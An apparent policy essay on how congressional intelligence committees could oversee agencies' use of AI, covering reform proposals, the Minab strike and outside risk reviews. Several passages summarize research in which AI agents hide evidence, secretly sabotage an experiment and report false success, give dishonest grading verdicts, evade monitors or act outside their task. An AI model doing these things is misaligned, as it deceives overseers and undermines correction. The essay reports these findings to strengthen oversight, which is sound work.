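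Some findings would stay useful after the model was replaced, because an agency that installed one model without testing it properly, or ignored an engineer who raised a problem, could easily do the same with the next. The interrogations had ended long before the CIA study came out, so the study is most valuable today for what it revealed about how the agency manages risky programs and what the agency tells Congress.

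Years after the event, an AI model could also be a better source than a human witness. CIA officers forgot things, retired or had lawyers who told them to keep quiet. A stored copy of a model doesn't change, so investigators could give it the original documents again and see whether it made the same mistake. They would need the exact version, its instructions and the data it had used. The supplier, which has no duty to inform the committees, might hold some of these.

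As soon as the committee suspected a problem, it would therefore have to ask the agency to save all of this. The committee learned about the interrogation tapes two years after the CIA had destroyed them. A technician clearing space for a new model could permanently delete the old one without knowing that Congress might want it.

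## Whether anyone can tell the committees what an AI system did

Even if an agency saved every model and log, someone would still have to work out what a system did and why. Ashley Deeks, the law professor who coined the term "double black box", doubts that Congress can count on getting a good explanation.

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks writes that secrecy already makes the executive branch hard to check, and that courts mostly defer to the president. AI makes this worse, because even programmers generally can't see why a system made a particular recommendation. Officials who refused to explain a secret decision used to at least know the explanation themselves, but officials who rely on AI may not.

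Deeks thinks this will complicate four questions that overseers ask about any secret activity:

- Was it legal? The answer may depend on how an AI tool works. Patel notes that agency lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it.
- Was it a good idea? Overseers would have to judge the quality of the AI's predictions as well as the officials' reasoning.
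- Who is responsible for a mistake? It could be the officer who used the system, the official who bought it or the company that built it.
- Can the government justify it? Officials can already use secrecy to avoid defending a decision, and now they may have no real explanation to hide.

All of this can happen even when officials are honest, and Deeks says she is not accusing them of bad intent or incompetence. Their honesty matters here because the committees were created to deal with officials who hid things.

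### Three ways to mislead a committee

A committee could be misinformed about an AI system because the agency lies, because the agency doesn't know what happened, or because everyone is relying on an account that AI wrote.

| Failure | What the agency head knows | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | The truth | Subpoenas, sworn testimony and whistleblowers |
| Ignorance | Less than the truth | Logs and tests, examined by someone who understands them |
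| AI-written briefings | Whatever the AI included | The original records, checked by other means |

Concealment is the failure Congress had in mind in the 1970s, and AI could make it easier, because an official who wants a record changed may no longer need to find a willing colleague. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put AI agents in a simulation in which a company's founder wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. They ran it 20 times for each model and counted how often the agent altered company records in a way that could hide evidence. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The researchers were looking for failures, so these rates don't predict how often agents would do this in real workplaces.

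There is good evidence that even the companies that build AI models can miss serious problems with them. In 2026 AI agents attacked several outside organizations without permission. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May and that independent researchers discovered the attack months later. Anthropic overlooked a gap in one of its safety filters for eleven months, according to a blog post about the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A committee that subpoenaed either company before the company knew of the problem would have obtained nothing useful, except perhaps unexamined raw logs.

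A developer can also know what its AI did but misjudge why. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes complaints from a critic, Nathan Calvin. By his account, Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, calling them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the company could have handled this better. An intelligence agency using someone else's model would have even less information about why the model acted as it did.

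AI-written briefings are the newest of the three problems. The CIA plans to have AI help draft its analysts' judgments, and it might naturally use the same tools for letters to Congress. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for a research team whose experiment it had objected to. It secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would do nothing, then posted a summary that said the run had completed successfully and didn't mention the replacement. When the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved file and whether the summary left out any changes, it admitted what it had done.

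Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the other eleven models never did so in a combined 200 runs, though many interfered openly. The project leader's questions are a useful example for a committee, since "Did anyone or anything change the approved procedure?" is much harder to evade than "Did it go well?" But she could ask them because she knew the approved procedure.

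AI can help check a briefing too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from its own models. This is a reasonable extra check, but a model may miss the same things when reviewing an assessment that it missed when doing the work. If copies of one model do a task, summarize it for the agency head, and check the summary for Congress, their agreement is weak evidence that the summary is right.

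### A scenario: priorities that nobody changed

The following is a scenario, and no public evidence shows that it has happened. An agency uses AI to decide how its linguists spend their time. The developers want the system to favor important subjects, so they reward it when a linguist's work ends up in a report that senior officials read. But officials mostly read about countries already in the news, so the system learns to favor those.

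Linguists start out spending 100 hours a week on a suspected biological weapons program in a quiet country. The system cuts this by 5% a month, which looks like normal variation. That leaves 54 hours a week after one year and 29 after two. Fewer hours produce fewer reports, and the system treats the drop in reports as further evidence that the subject doesn't matter.

The agency head then tells the committees that biological weapons remain a top priority. This is honest, because the agency's official list of priorities hasn't changed. An AI-drafted annual report adds that translated intercepts about the program have fallen by about 70%. That is accurate too, but a senator could easily conclude that the foreign government is giving up.

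No official intended any of this, and nobody made a decision that the agency had to report. A committee could still catch the shift without understanding AI, by asking how many hours linguists spent on each subject this year and two years ago. It would be harder to catch a system that shifted work in ways no single number would show, such as by assigning less experienced linguists to the same subject.

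A system might also shift an agency's work because it objects to part of it. Lynch and colleagues tested this by asking models to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions. The other AI had refused in all 18 cases, on subjects such as mass surveillance, so the correct answer was "non-compliant". The judging models learned that developers would use that answer to train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of its 90 attempts. In one attempt, it wrote that the literal answer would be "non-compliant" before answering "compliant".

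If an intelligence agency's AI secretly understated the value of everything collected under Section 702, it would be settling a question Congress has spent the year fighting over, and the committees would be debating the program's usefulness with false figures. Many people would sympathize with a model that resisted helping to train others for mass surveillance. A human analyst with the same objections, however, could resign or complain to the inspector general.

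The researchers chose subjects that Claude models tend to care about, so this result is a poor basis for comparing companies. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's wrong answers to 6.7%, and the model usually declined to answer instead, which is much safer because somebody can see a refusal.

### What outside experts found at Anthropic

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, has published the closest thing to the review a committee would need. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. Anthropic had rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

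METR published the review on October 20. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their own work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them trustworthy. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

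Reassurance based on a model's limits becomes outdated as models improve, so a committee that heard "low risk" in 2026 would have to ask again about every new model. The withheld examples show why a committee should read an agency's internal assessment instead of the version prepared for others. The risk assessed was catastrophe, so a model could pass easily and still leave inconvenient intercepts out of its reports.

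Better access only partly solves the problem. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that on October 15 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team. They got company computers and desks, and Anthropic had no veto over their published risk analysis. On November 5 METR published a more detailed study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

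On the same day, METR published another review based on this closer access, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

The intelligence committees have stronger legal rights than METR, which saw what Anthropic chose to show it. They can demand an agency's records and read the secrets that are redacted for the public. They have far less expertise, though, and more expertise wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. The researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether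 training simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

### Harder to monitor

Many AI systems write out their reasoning as they work, and monitors, which are often other AI systems, read it for signs of trouble. This reasoning is some of the best evidence about AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

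Recent models can solve much harder problems without writing down their reasoning than earlier models could. They are also better at keeping certain things out of their written reasoning when testers ask them to, though they do this less reliably over very long texts. When testers told models to break out of weak simulated restrictions, recent models evaded detection more often than earlier ones if the monitor had access only to their actions.

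AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they think somebody is watching. In one evaluation, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in a test. This doesn't prove that the suspicion improved the model's behavior, but it makes good behavior in the test less reassuring.

These tests don't measure how often models hide anything in ordinary use. The models left out parts of their reasoning because the testers had explicitly told them to, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The technical paper behind its findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), says some properties weakened faster than AISI had expected in May, when it published a report on how oversight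 of AI might deteriorate.

AISI also had an incident of its own during a test of hacking skills, when AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, far outside their task. The institute reported this publicly in August and paused its riskiest tests of this kind. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what the institute changed before resuming, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run. AISI is full of specialists and was looking for dangerous behavior, while an intelligence agency that installs an AI system to speed up translation may have neither advantage.

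Congress could be misled by a log that looks complete but omits the real reason for a decision. An agent might leave an intercept out of an assessment because analysts prefer simpler reports, but write in its reasoning that the source seemed unreliable. An investigator who had only the log would probably believe that explanation.

### The school in Minab

The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, shows how long AI's role in a disaster can stay in dispute. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school on the first day of the war. At least 123 children died, and a UN mission put the total death toll at 157. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time.

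Most of what the public knows about the cause of the strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026) relayed the story in a partisan newsletter under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which is stronger than the findings the article describes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

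The companies' statements don't settle much:

- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
- Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Next Web reported this in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

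David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a human made the final decision, but he was giving an opinion at a conference.

The Pentagon had not released findings from its investigation of the Iran school strike by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). It began the investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike. It also delayed a review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress publicly demanded the results in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

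Palantir and Bloomberg's sources could both be right. If someone gave Maven old information about the site, the software might have recommended the school while working as Palantir intended. The officers might then have approved the target too quickly because they trusted the software. To assign blame, Congress would need to know what data Maven had, whether it showed the officers how old the data was, and how long they spent checking the target.

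Amodei's answer is the most worrying part for future oversight. The military knows how it used Maven, but Anthropic trained Claude, the model inside it, and apparently doesn't know what the military did with it. A committee that questioned only one of them would get an incomplete account, even from an honest witness. Deeks warned of a similar problem in her 2025 book, writing that legislators might not know what part autonomous systems had played in civilian deaths.

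### What AI makes easier to investigate

There is a good case that AI will be easier to investigate than people, whose reasoning is also hard to inspect. Nobody can observe why an analyst wrote "probably", and she may not know herself. Congress has only ever been able to question her, read what she wrote at the time and compare her account with other people's.

Rein (2026) says in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that the AI agents in this year's incidents were still fairly bad at concealment and left traces in their written reasoning and in logs. Rein links to an OpenAI report on an agent that contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. By contrast, the Senate committee learned about the CIA's interrogations several years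 after they began.

Rerunning a stored model can also reveal the cause of a decision without anyone having to believe the model's explanation. In their experiment with the dishonest judges, Lynch and colleagues kept each case the same except for one sentence, which they changed so that "compliant" became the answer that developers would train against. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of wrong answers fell from 74.4% to 3.3%, which is strong evidence that the consequences of the answer had caused most of the errors.

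The same method could help with Minab. If the Pentagon saved the system and its data from February 28, testers could give it a current satellite image of the site and see whether it still recommended the school. If it did, much of the fault would lie with the software. If it didn't, the old image was probably decisive. Testers couldn't rerun the decision of the officer who approved the target, so the evidence on the role of human trust in the machine would still be partly testimony.

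### What a reliable rerun needs

A rerun needs the original model, its instructions, the same tools, and the databases as they stood that day. An agent that searched a database in March may get different results in November, because people have added and deleted records since. A model's output also varies from one run to the next, so one rerun isn't enough. If a model makes a certain serious error in 3% of runs, the chance that the error won't appear in any of 50 reruns is about 22%. With 100 reruns, the chance falls to about 5%.

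Investigators would also need help from the supplier. They could show by experiment that a model underestimates militias, but they might have to learn what the company rewarded during training to find out whether the next version would do the same. Companies guard this information closely, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's work show. An agency could include access for investigators in its contract, but it would have to do so before anything went wrong.

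The hardest requirement to meet is a record that reflects the real causes of a decision. If separate software logs an AI agent's actions, the log can reliably show whether the agent opened a particular intercept. Rein argues that agencies and companies should protect this software as carefully as their most important security systems, because a log the agent can edit is worthless as evidence.

A record of an agent's reasons is less trustworthy. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when written reasoning is the main clue. Reruns partly avoid this problem because they test what changes the system's behavior and don't depend on its explanation. But a model that recognized a rerun as a test might behave better than it had the first time. This should be less likely with the original files than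 with an invented exercise, because the original files contain fewer signs of a test. It could still happen, so if a model behaved badly in March and perfectly in 100 reruns, the committee wouldn't know whether the March failure was rare or the model had noticed the test.

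## Proposals to strengthen the committees

A committee can't rerun an agency's model without someone who knows how. Most proposals for strengthening the committees predate that problem and would give members better advice, longer service or more control over money. Several of them need only a change in House rules, which the new Democratic majority could make in January. The committees' own bills for fiscal 2027 would add rules on AI.

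### A cleared aide for each House member

Every member of the Senate committee can choose a staff designee, and reformers have wanted the same for the House since at least 2016. The simplest way would be for each member of the House committee to pick one aide for the committee to hire. These aides would have to work only for the committee, because House rules don't let personal aides see sensitive compartmented information (SCI). A member who doubted an AI system could then get advice from someone who didn't work for the chair.

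The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was skeptical. Its *Enhancing Congressional Intelligence Committee Effectiveness* (2019) argued that House terms are too short for members and aides to build a working relationship, that so many aides might be hard to manage, and that few in the House wanted the change. The paper drew on a discussion with former committee staff and security officials.

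Short terms are a good objection to clearing more aides, since an aide who started in January 2027 and waited a year for a clearance would have about ten months left before the next election. Members could avoid the wait by choosing people who already have SCI approval. Secrecy is a weaker objection, since CNAS found no credible evidence that clearing a few dozen more aides would harm national security if they went through the same checks as executive branch officials.

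Designees would not help with briefings limited to eight members. They might not know much about AI either, because a member could reasonably prefer a trusted generalist.

### Engineers and auditors

A small technical unit could test AI models and read their logs for the committees. It might have eight engineers with security clearances, serving both parties and perhaps both committees. If each engineer cost $250,000 a year, the unit would cost $2 million, or about $1 for every $41,000 in the national intelligence budget request. Recruiting the engineers would be harder than funding the unit, because AI companies pay far more than Congress does.

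The Senate's 2027 bill doesn't create such a unit. It would set up a fellowship for agency employees to work temporarily at technology companies, which would give the agencies expertise that the committees would still lack. Congress had its own source of technical advice until 1995, when it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science.

The committees could get some expertise faster by consulting outside experts. In its report on the bill, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence supports faster clearances, or one-time access to classified information, for leading AI vendors and researchers so that they can help counter foreign threats. A committee could ask for the same arrangement for an academic who is helping it question an agency about its AI.

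Zegart favored wider audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which would draw on people who already work for Congress. The Director of National Intelligence has a say over GAO's role, but the Senate committee does use the office. In the same report, the committee directs GAO to examine how intelligence agencies help vet visa applications from Chinese students and researchers, and to brief the committee within 180 days. The committee also backs GAO's December 2025 findings that the government's data on security clearances has serious reliability problems.

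A committee could ask for a similar audit of one AI system. GAO might check whether the agency knew which version it was running, whether anyone had tested that version, and what managers did about any failures. This would suit auditors because they wouldn't need to decide whether the system was right about a foreign government. But it would show only whether the agency followed a sensible process, not whether the system's reports were any good.

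### Term limits and party balance

The 9/11 Commission recommended ending term limits on the intelligence committees, but only the Senate has done so. Dropping the House limit would require no spending and would let experienced members stay, though they would still need to learn how AI systems fail. The House has little incentive to act quickly, because rotation lets more members serve on the committee.

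The Commission also suggested merging the two committees into a joint committee. House and Senate members could then share a few scarce engineers, and agencies would have to brief only one group. But if the joint committee missed a problem, no second committee could catch it. Congress has never adopted the idea.

CNAS was more worried about partisanship. It wanted the majority party to have a one-seat margin on the House committee, then split 13 to 9, as it did on the Senate committee. The senior minority member would become vice chairman and run hearings when the chair was away, and the leaders of both parties would have to approve each other's choices for the top two posts.

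The Senate committee's meeting on May 20, 2026, is a fair test of the one-seat majority. The committee approved the whole bill by 14 votes to 3, with support from both parties. But three votes on proposals by Ron Wyden split 9 to 8, with every Republican on the same side. One of those votes blocked two of his amendments to the classified annex on the grounds that he had filed them late. Wyden said he had submitted them five days before the meeting, and that he couldn't recall the committee refusing to consider such an amendment in more than 25 years.

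A one-seat majority doesn't stop members from voting with their party, as CNAS acknowledged, but it does mean that a single Republican could have changed any of those three results.

### Authority over money

Giving the intelligence committees power over appropriations would make their threats believable, but the Senate rejected the idea 73 to 24. Even a chairman's support may not be enough, since Richard Burr had co-sponsored a resolution to move that power to the Senate committee, and the committee still lacked it when he was chairman.

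CNAS thought the change was unlikely to pass and that nobody had shown it would work. It suggested that the leaders of the intelligence and appropriations committees meet twice a year to go over the main points of the authorization bill, preferably under a rule requiring it. It also wanted Congress to make more of the intelligence budget public so that more members could ask questions about it.

Those meetings would make it harder for an agency to take a rejected program quietly to the appropriators, but they wouldn't force anyone to follow the intelligence committees' advice. From 2005 through 2009, Congress enacted no intelligence authorization act, and the agencies still received funding.

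Neither a merger nor regular meetings would reveal AI work that grows inside an existing contract.

### What the new laws would do about AI

Congress passed the fiscal 2026 intelligence act on December 17, 2025, as part of the annual defense act, according to *Warner, Cotton Statements on Passage of Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025), from Senator Mark Warner's office. One of its AI measures requires agencies to remove certain applications, such as the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, from national security systems. The Senate's 2027 bill would extend this to products from any Chinese company on several US government blacklists. These rules protect the agencies from foreign AI but give the committees little information about how the agencies use American AI.

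The House committee approved its 2027 bill in July, two months after the Senate committee. This table compares their main provisions on AI.

| Provision | Bill | Main purpose | What the committees would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| More money for the most advanced models | House | Adoption | No reports on use in the public summary |
| A chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, required by law | House | Adoption and coordination | A named official to question |
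| A larger role for the NSA's AI Security Center | Both | Security | Little directly |
| Reports on novel uses of AI | Senate | Oversight | Notice of planned uses and their risks |
| A review of AI in lethal targeting | Senate | Oversight | A report on the tools in use |
| Policy guidance on AI agents | Senate | Safer adoption | A policy they can hold agencies to |
| Research on how AI could escalate a conflict or interact with hostile AI | Senate | Safety | The findings |

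The House bill mainly speeds up AI adoption. Its ban on hiding financial information from the committees would help with oversight, but it applies to all spending and does not address how a model behaves. The Senate bill does more to make agencies explain their use of AI. In *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from his office, Warner described the bill as improving both support for AI and oversight of it, which seems fair.

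The two bills also complement each other, perhaps by accident. The Senate bill tells the intelligence community's chief AI officer to review how agencies label AI-generated intelligence and control what AI agents can access. Avril Haines, President Biden's Director of National Intelligence, had appointed someone to that job, but Federal News Network reported in July that the post had no basis in law and that it was unclear whether anyone held it. If Congress passed only the Senate's version, it might be assigning this work to a vacant post.

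The bill's labels on AI output may cover less than their supporters suggest. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, describes clear marks on "all outputs from an AI system". According to the committee's report, however, agencies must label only the outputs they use for lethal targeting. For other intelligence, the bill only calls for a review of existing labeling policies. A general rule would be more useful to the committees, because an aide who wants to check a sample of AI-written reports first has to know which reports AI wrote.

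Wyden called the Senate bill a "dramatic retreat" from oversight. The bill would end Senate confirmation for several posts, including the top lawyers at the CIA and at the office of the Director of National Intelligence. Those lawyers may have to decide whether a new AI system is legal, and a confirmation hearing lets senators ask them about it under oath. The bill could give the committees more reports about AI but take away one of their chances to question the people responsible for it.

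### Will Congress pass them?

Neither bill had become law by early December. The intelligence bill usually passes as part of the defense bill, which has met unusually strong opposition this year. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July because of the war with Iran. A week later, the House passed its own version 216 to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

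On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began the process for a large year-end package that could combine the defense bill with a farm bill and money to keep the government open after December 11. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that negotiators might release a text that weekend but had not decided what to do about Iran.

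The package may pass without some of the AI provisions. The House committee's 2026 bill included major reforms to open-source intelligence that were left out of the final law. If the package fails, both 2027 bills expire with this Congress on January 3, and the new committees would have to start again.

### Reports on AI failures

Kelly's amendment on novel uses would have agencies tell the committees about an AI system's risks, planned tests and safeguards. It is the bill's most direct response to members not knowing what to ask. But it covers systems that agencies are considering, and the committees also need to know which systems are already running and what has gone wrong with them.

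Agencies could give the committees a short list of every important system, with its supplier, current version and last test date, and update it whenever a version changed. A second rule could set a numerical threshold for a "significant" failure instead of leaving that judgment to the agency. For example, an agency might have to notify the committees within 14 days if any check of at least 100 cases found an error rate twice that in the system's official tests.

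Suppose a translation system had a 2% error rate in its official tests, and an engineer later finds 9 serious errors in 150 messages, a rate of 6%. The agency would have to report this even if its head thought the errors were minor. An agency could avoid reporting by not checking, so the rule would need to require a minimum number of checks a year and have someone independent choose the cases.

### Stronger inspectors general

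An inspector general would be a natural choice for that job. The House bill would give the intelligence community's inspector general the same law enforcement powers that inspectors general in cabinet departments have, including the power to make arrests and carry out search warrants. Rick Crawford has pushed for this with Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee.

The current inspector general, Christopher Fox, told members in a written statement in June that an office with these powers could have caught past abuses sooner, preserved evidence and protected whistleblowers. Fox was asking for more power for his own office, but cases like David Rush's fraud show why the office might need it.

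Police powers would help most when somebody suspects a crime. For example, an inspector who could get a search warrant might preserve a model that an official was about to delete. If a model has learned to omit inconvenient intercepts but everyone involved is honest, the inspector would need engineers more than law enforcement agents.

Inspectors also depend on employees who come forward. The Senate bill would require inspectors to tell a whistleblower within seven days how to contact the committees securely. Wyden wanted the bill to also restore protections that the committee had approved in earlier years, but he lost the vote 8 to 9. He points out that the details of a complaint can still reach the agency's director, which may deter people from reporting.

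### Deeks's proposals

Ashley Deeks proposes that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI somewhat as it regulates covert action. A law would require senior officials to approve such systems and tell Congress about them. The main benefit would be making a named person take responsibility before the agency used the system, much as a president does by signing a finding.

Presidents can limit who hears about a covert action finding, and they might insist on the same exception for AI, which would weaken oversight. Congress would also have to define "high-risk". AI agents that contact foreign engineers would surely qualify, but a model that drafts routine threat reports might not, even if its small errors eventually caused patrol boats to leave a port they should have been guarding.

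Deeks also looks for help outside Congress, including from technology companies and foreign allies. An ally that receives an AI-written warning from the United States might refuse to act on it until someone explains where it came from. But allies and companies protect their own interests and have no duty to tell the committees what they learn.

### Using AI to read what agencies produce

The committees could also use AI themselves. In its 2027 report, the Senate committee already encourages the CIA to use AI to declassify the Church Committee's files faster. Those files became eligible for release in October 2026.

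The main benefit would be in dealing with volume. Suppose an agency writes 10,000 reports a year and 10 of them have serious flaws. A committee's AI system catches 90% of the flawed reports but also wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. It would flag 9 flawed reports and about 200 sound ones:

10 × 0.9 + 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 209

An aide could read those 209 reports, 9 of which are flawed, in about 35 hours at ten minutes each. A random selection of 209 reports would most likely include no flawed ones. The tool would make the aide's time about 43 times more productive, even though more than 95% of its warnings were false.

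To do this well, the tool would need access, on a computer that the committee controlled, to raw intelligence and agents' logs as well as finished reports. It could find an intercept missing from a report only by comparing the report with the intercepts that the agency had collected.

Agencies would have a serious objection to a committee computer system that held raw intelligence from all 18 of them, because it would be one of the most attractive targets in the world for foreign spies. It would be safer to leave the data with each agency and let the committee run its own software there. The committee would then need protection against searches like the one the CIA made of the Senate staff's files.

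The choice of supplier matters too. If the committee's tool and the agency's system are the same model, the tool may miss exactly the mistakes that the system makes. Imagine that the agency's model leaves out an important intercept in 5% of its reports:

- A checker that misses one omission in ten would leave 0.5% of the reports with an unnoticed omission.
- A copy of the same model that misses eight in ten would leave 4%, or eight times as many.

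Using another company's model should help, but different models learn from much of the same text and can miss the same things. A supplier that works for both the agencies and the committee also has a reason not to embarrass the agencies, which would almost certainly spend more than the committee.

The committee could measure how well its tool works without trusting anyone's claims. Its staff could take 50 sound reports, remove an important piece of evidence from each, and mix them with unaltered ones. If the tool found only 20 of the altered reports, the staff would know not to rely on it. The test requires little technical skill, though someone who knows the subject would have to make the changes realistic.

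### Secrecy, speed and burden

Agencies can object that nearly all of these proposals would let more people see secrets. The risk is small for a few dozen aides and larger for a system that reads raw intelligence. CNAS warned that giving every member of Congress equal access would probably make the executive branch share much less, including with the intelligence committees. That is a good reason to put new aides and engineers on the committees instead of spreading access across Congress.

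The need for speed is a stronger objection to testing than to reporting. An agency can send a notice and install a system the same day, because it doesn't need the committees' approval. An outside test could take weeks, and people can die if a threat is found late. But the CIA wants to finish most purchases within six months, so committee engineers could often run their tests while the agency was doing its own security checks.

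Writing reports takes people away from other work, and some reports go unread. The Senate bill itself would repeal some reports and briefings that the committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative. If each of the 18 agencies wrote five pages on each of ten new uses of AI every six months, the committees would get 1,800 pages a year. An agency might have AI write the reports and a committee might have AI summarize them, and then no person on either side would have thought about the risks. A one-page list of systems and a numerical rule for failures would be less work for the agencies and more useful to members.

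Better oversight also might not satisfy the public if it stays secret. When Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, the public's anger surprised officials, because they had briefed the committees on the program for years and judges had repeatedly approved it. CNAS therefore wants the committees to do more to inform the rest of Congress, for example through regular briefings. For AI, the committees could start by publishing how many systems the agencies use and how many failures the agencies have reported.

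| Proposal | Weakness it addresses | What it leaves untouched | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aide for each House committee member | Members depend on the leaders' staff | Small briefings; technical skill | The House |
| A cleared technical unit | Nobody is sure to be able to test models or read logs | Members' incentives; access to systems | Congress, with money for salaries |
| Wider GAO audits | Few outside checks | Whether a judgment is correct | Congress and the Director of National Intelligence |
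| No House term limits | Lost experience | Knowledge of AI | The House |
| A one-seat House majority | Partisanship | Voting by party | The House |
| Joining authorization and appropriation | Agencies go around the committees | Growth in AI that budgets don't show | Both chambers, against the appropriators' wishes |
| Reports on AI uses and failures | Members don't know what to ask about | Failures that nobody measures | Congress, by law; the Senate bill covers new uses |
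| Police powers for the inspector general | Crimes and destroyed evidence | Faults with no guilty person | Congress, by law; in the House bill |
| Deeks's approval rule | Nobody takes responsibility for risky AI | AI that seems routine | Congress, by law |
| AI that reads agency output | Too much material for a small staff | Shared blind spots; members' interest | The committees, with agencies' data |
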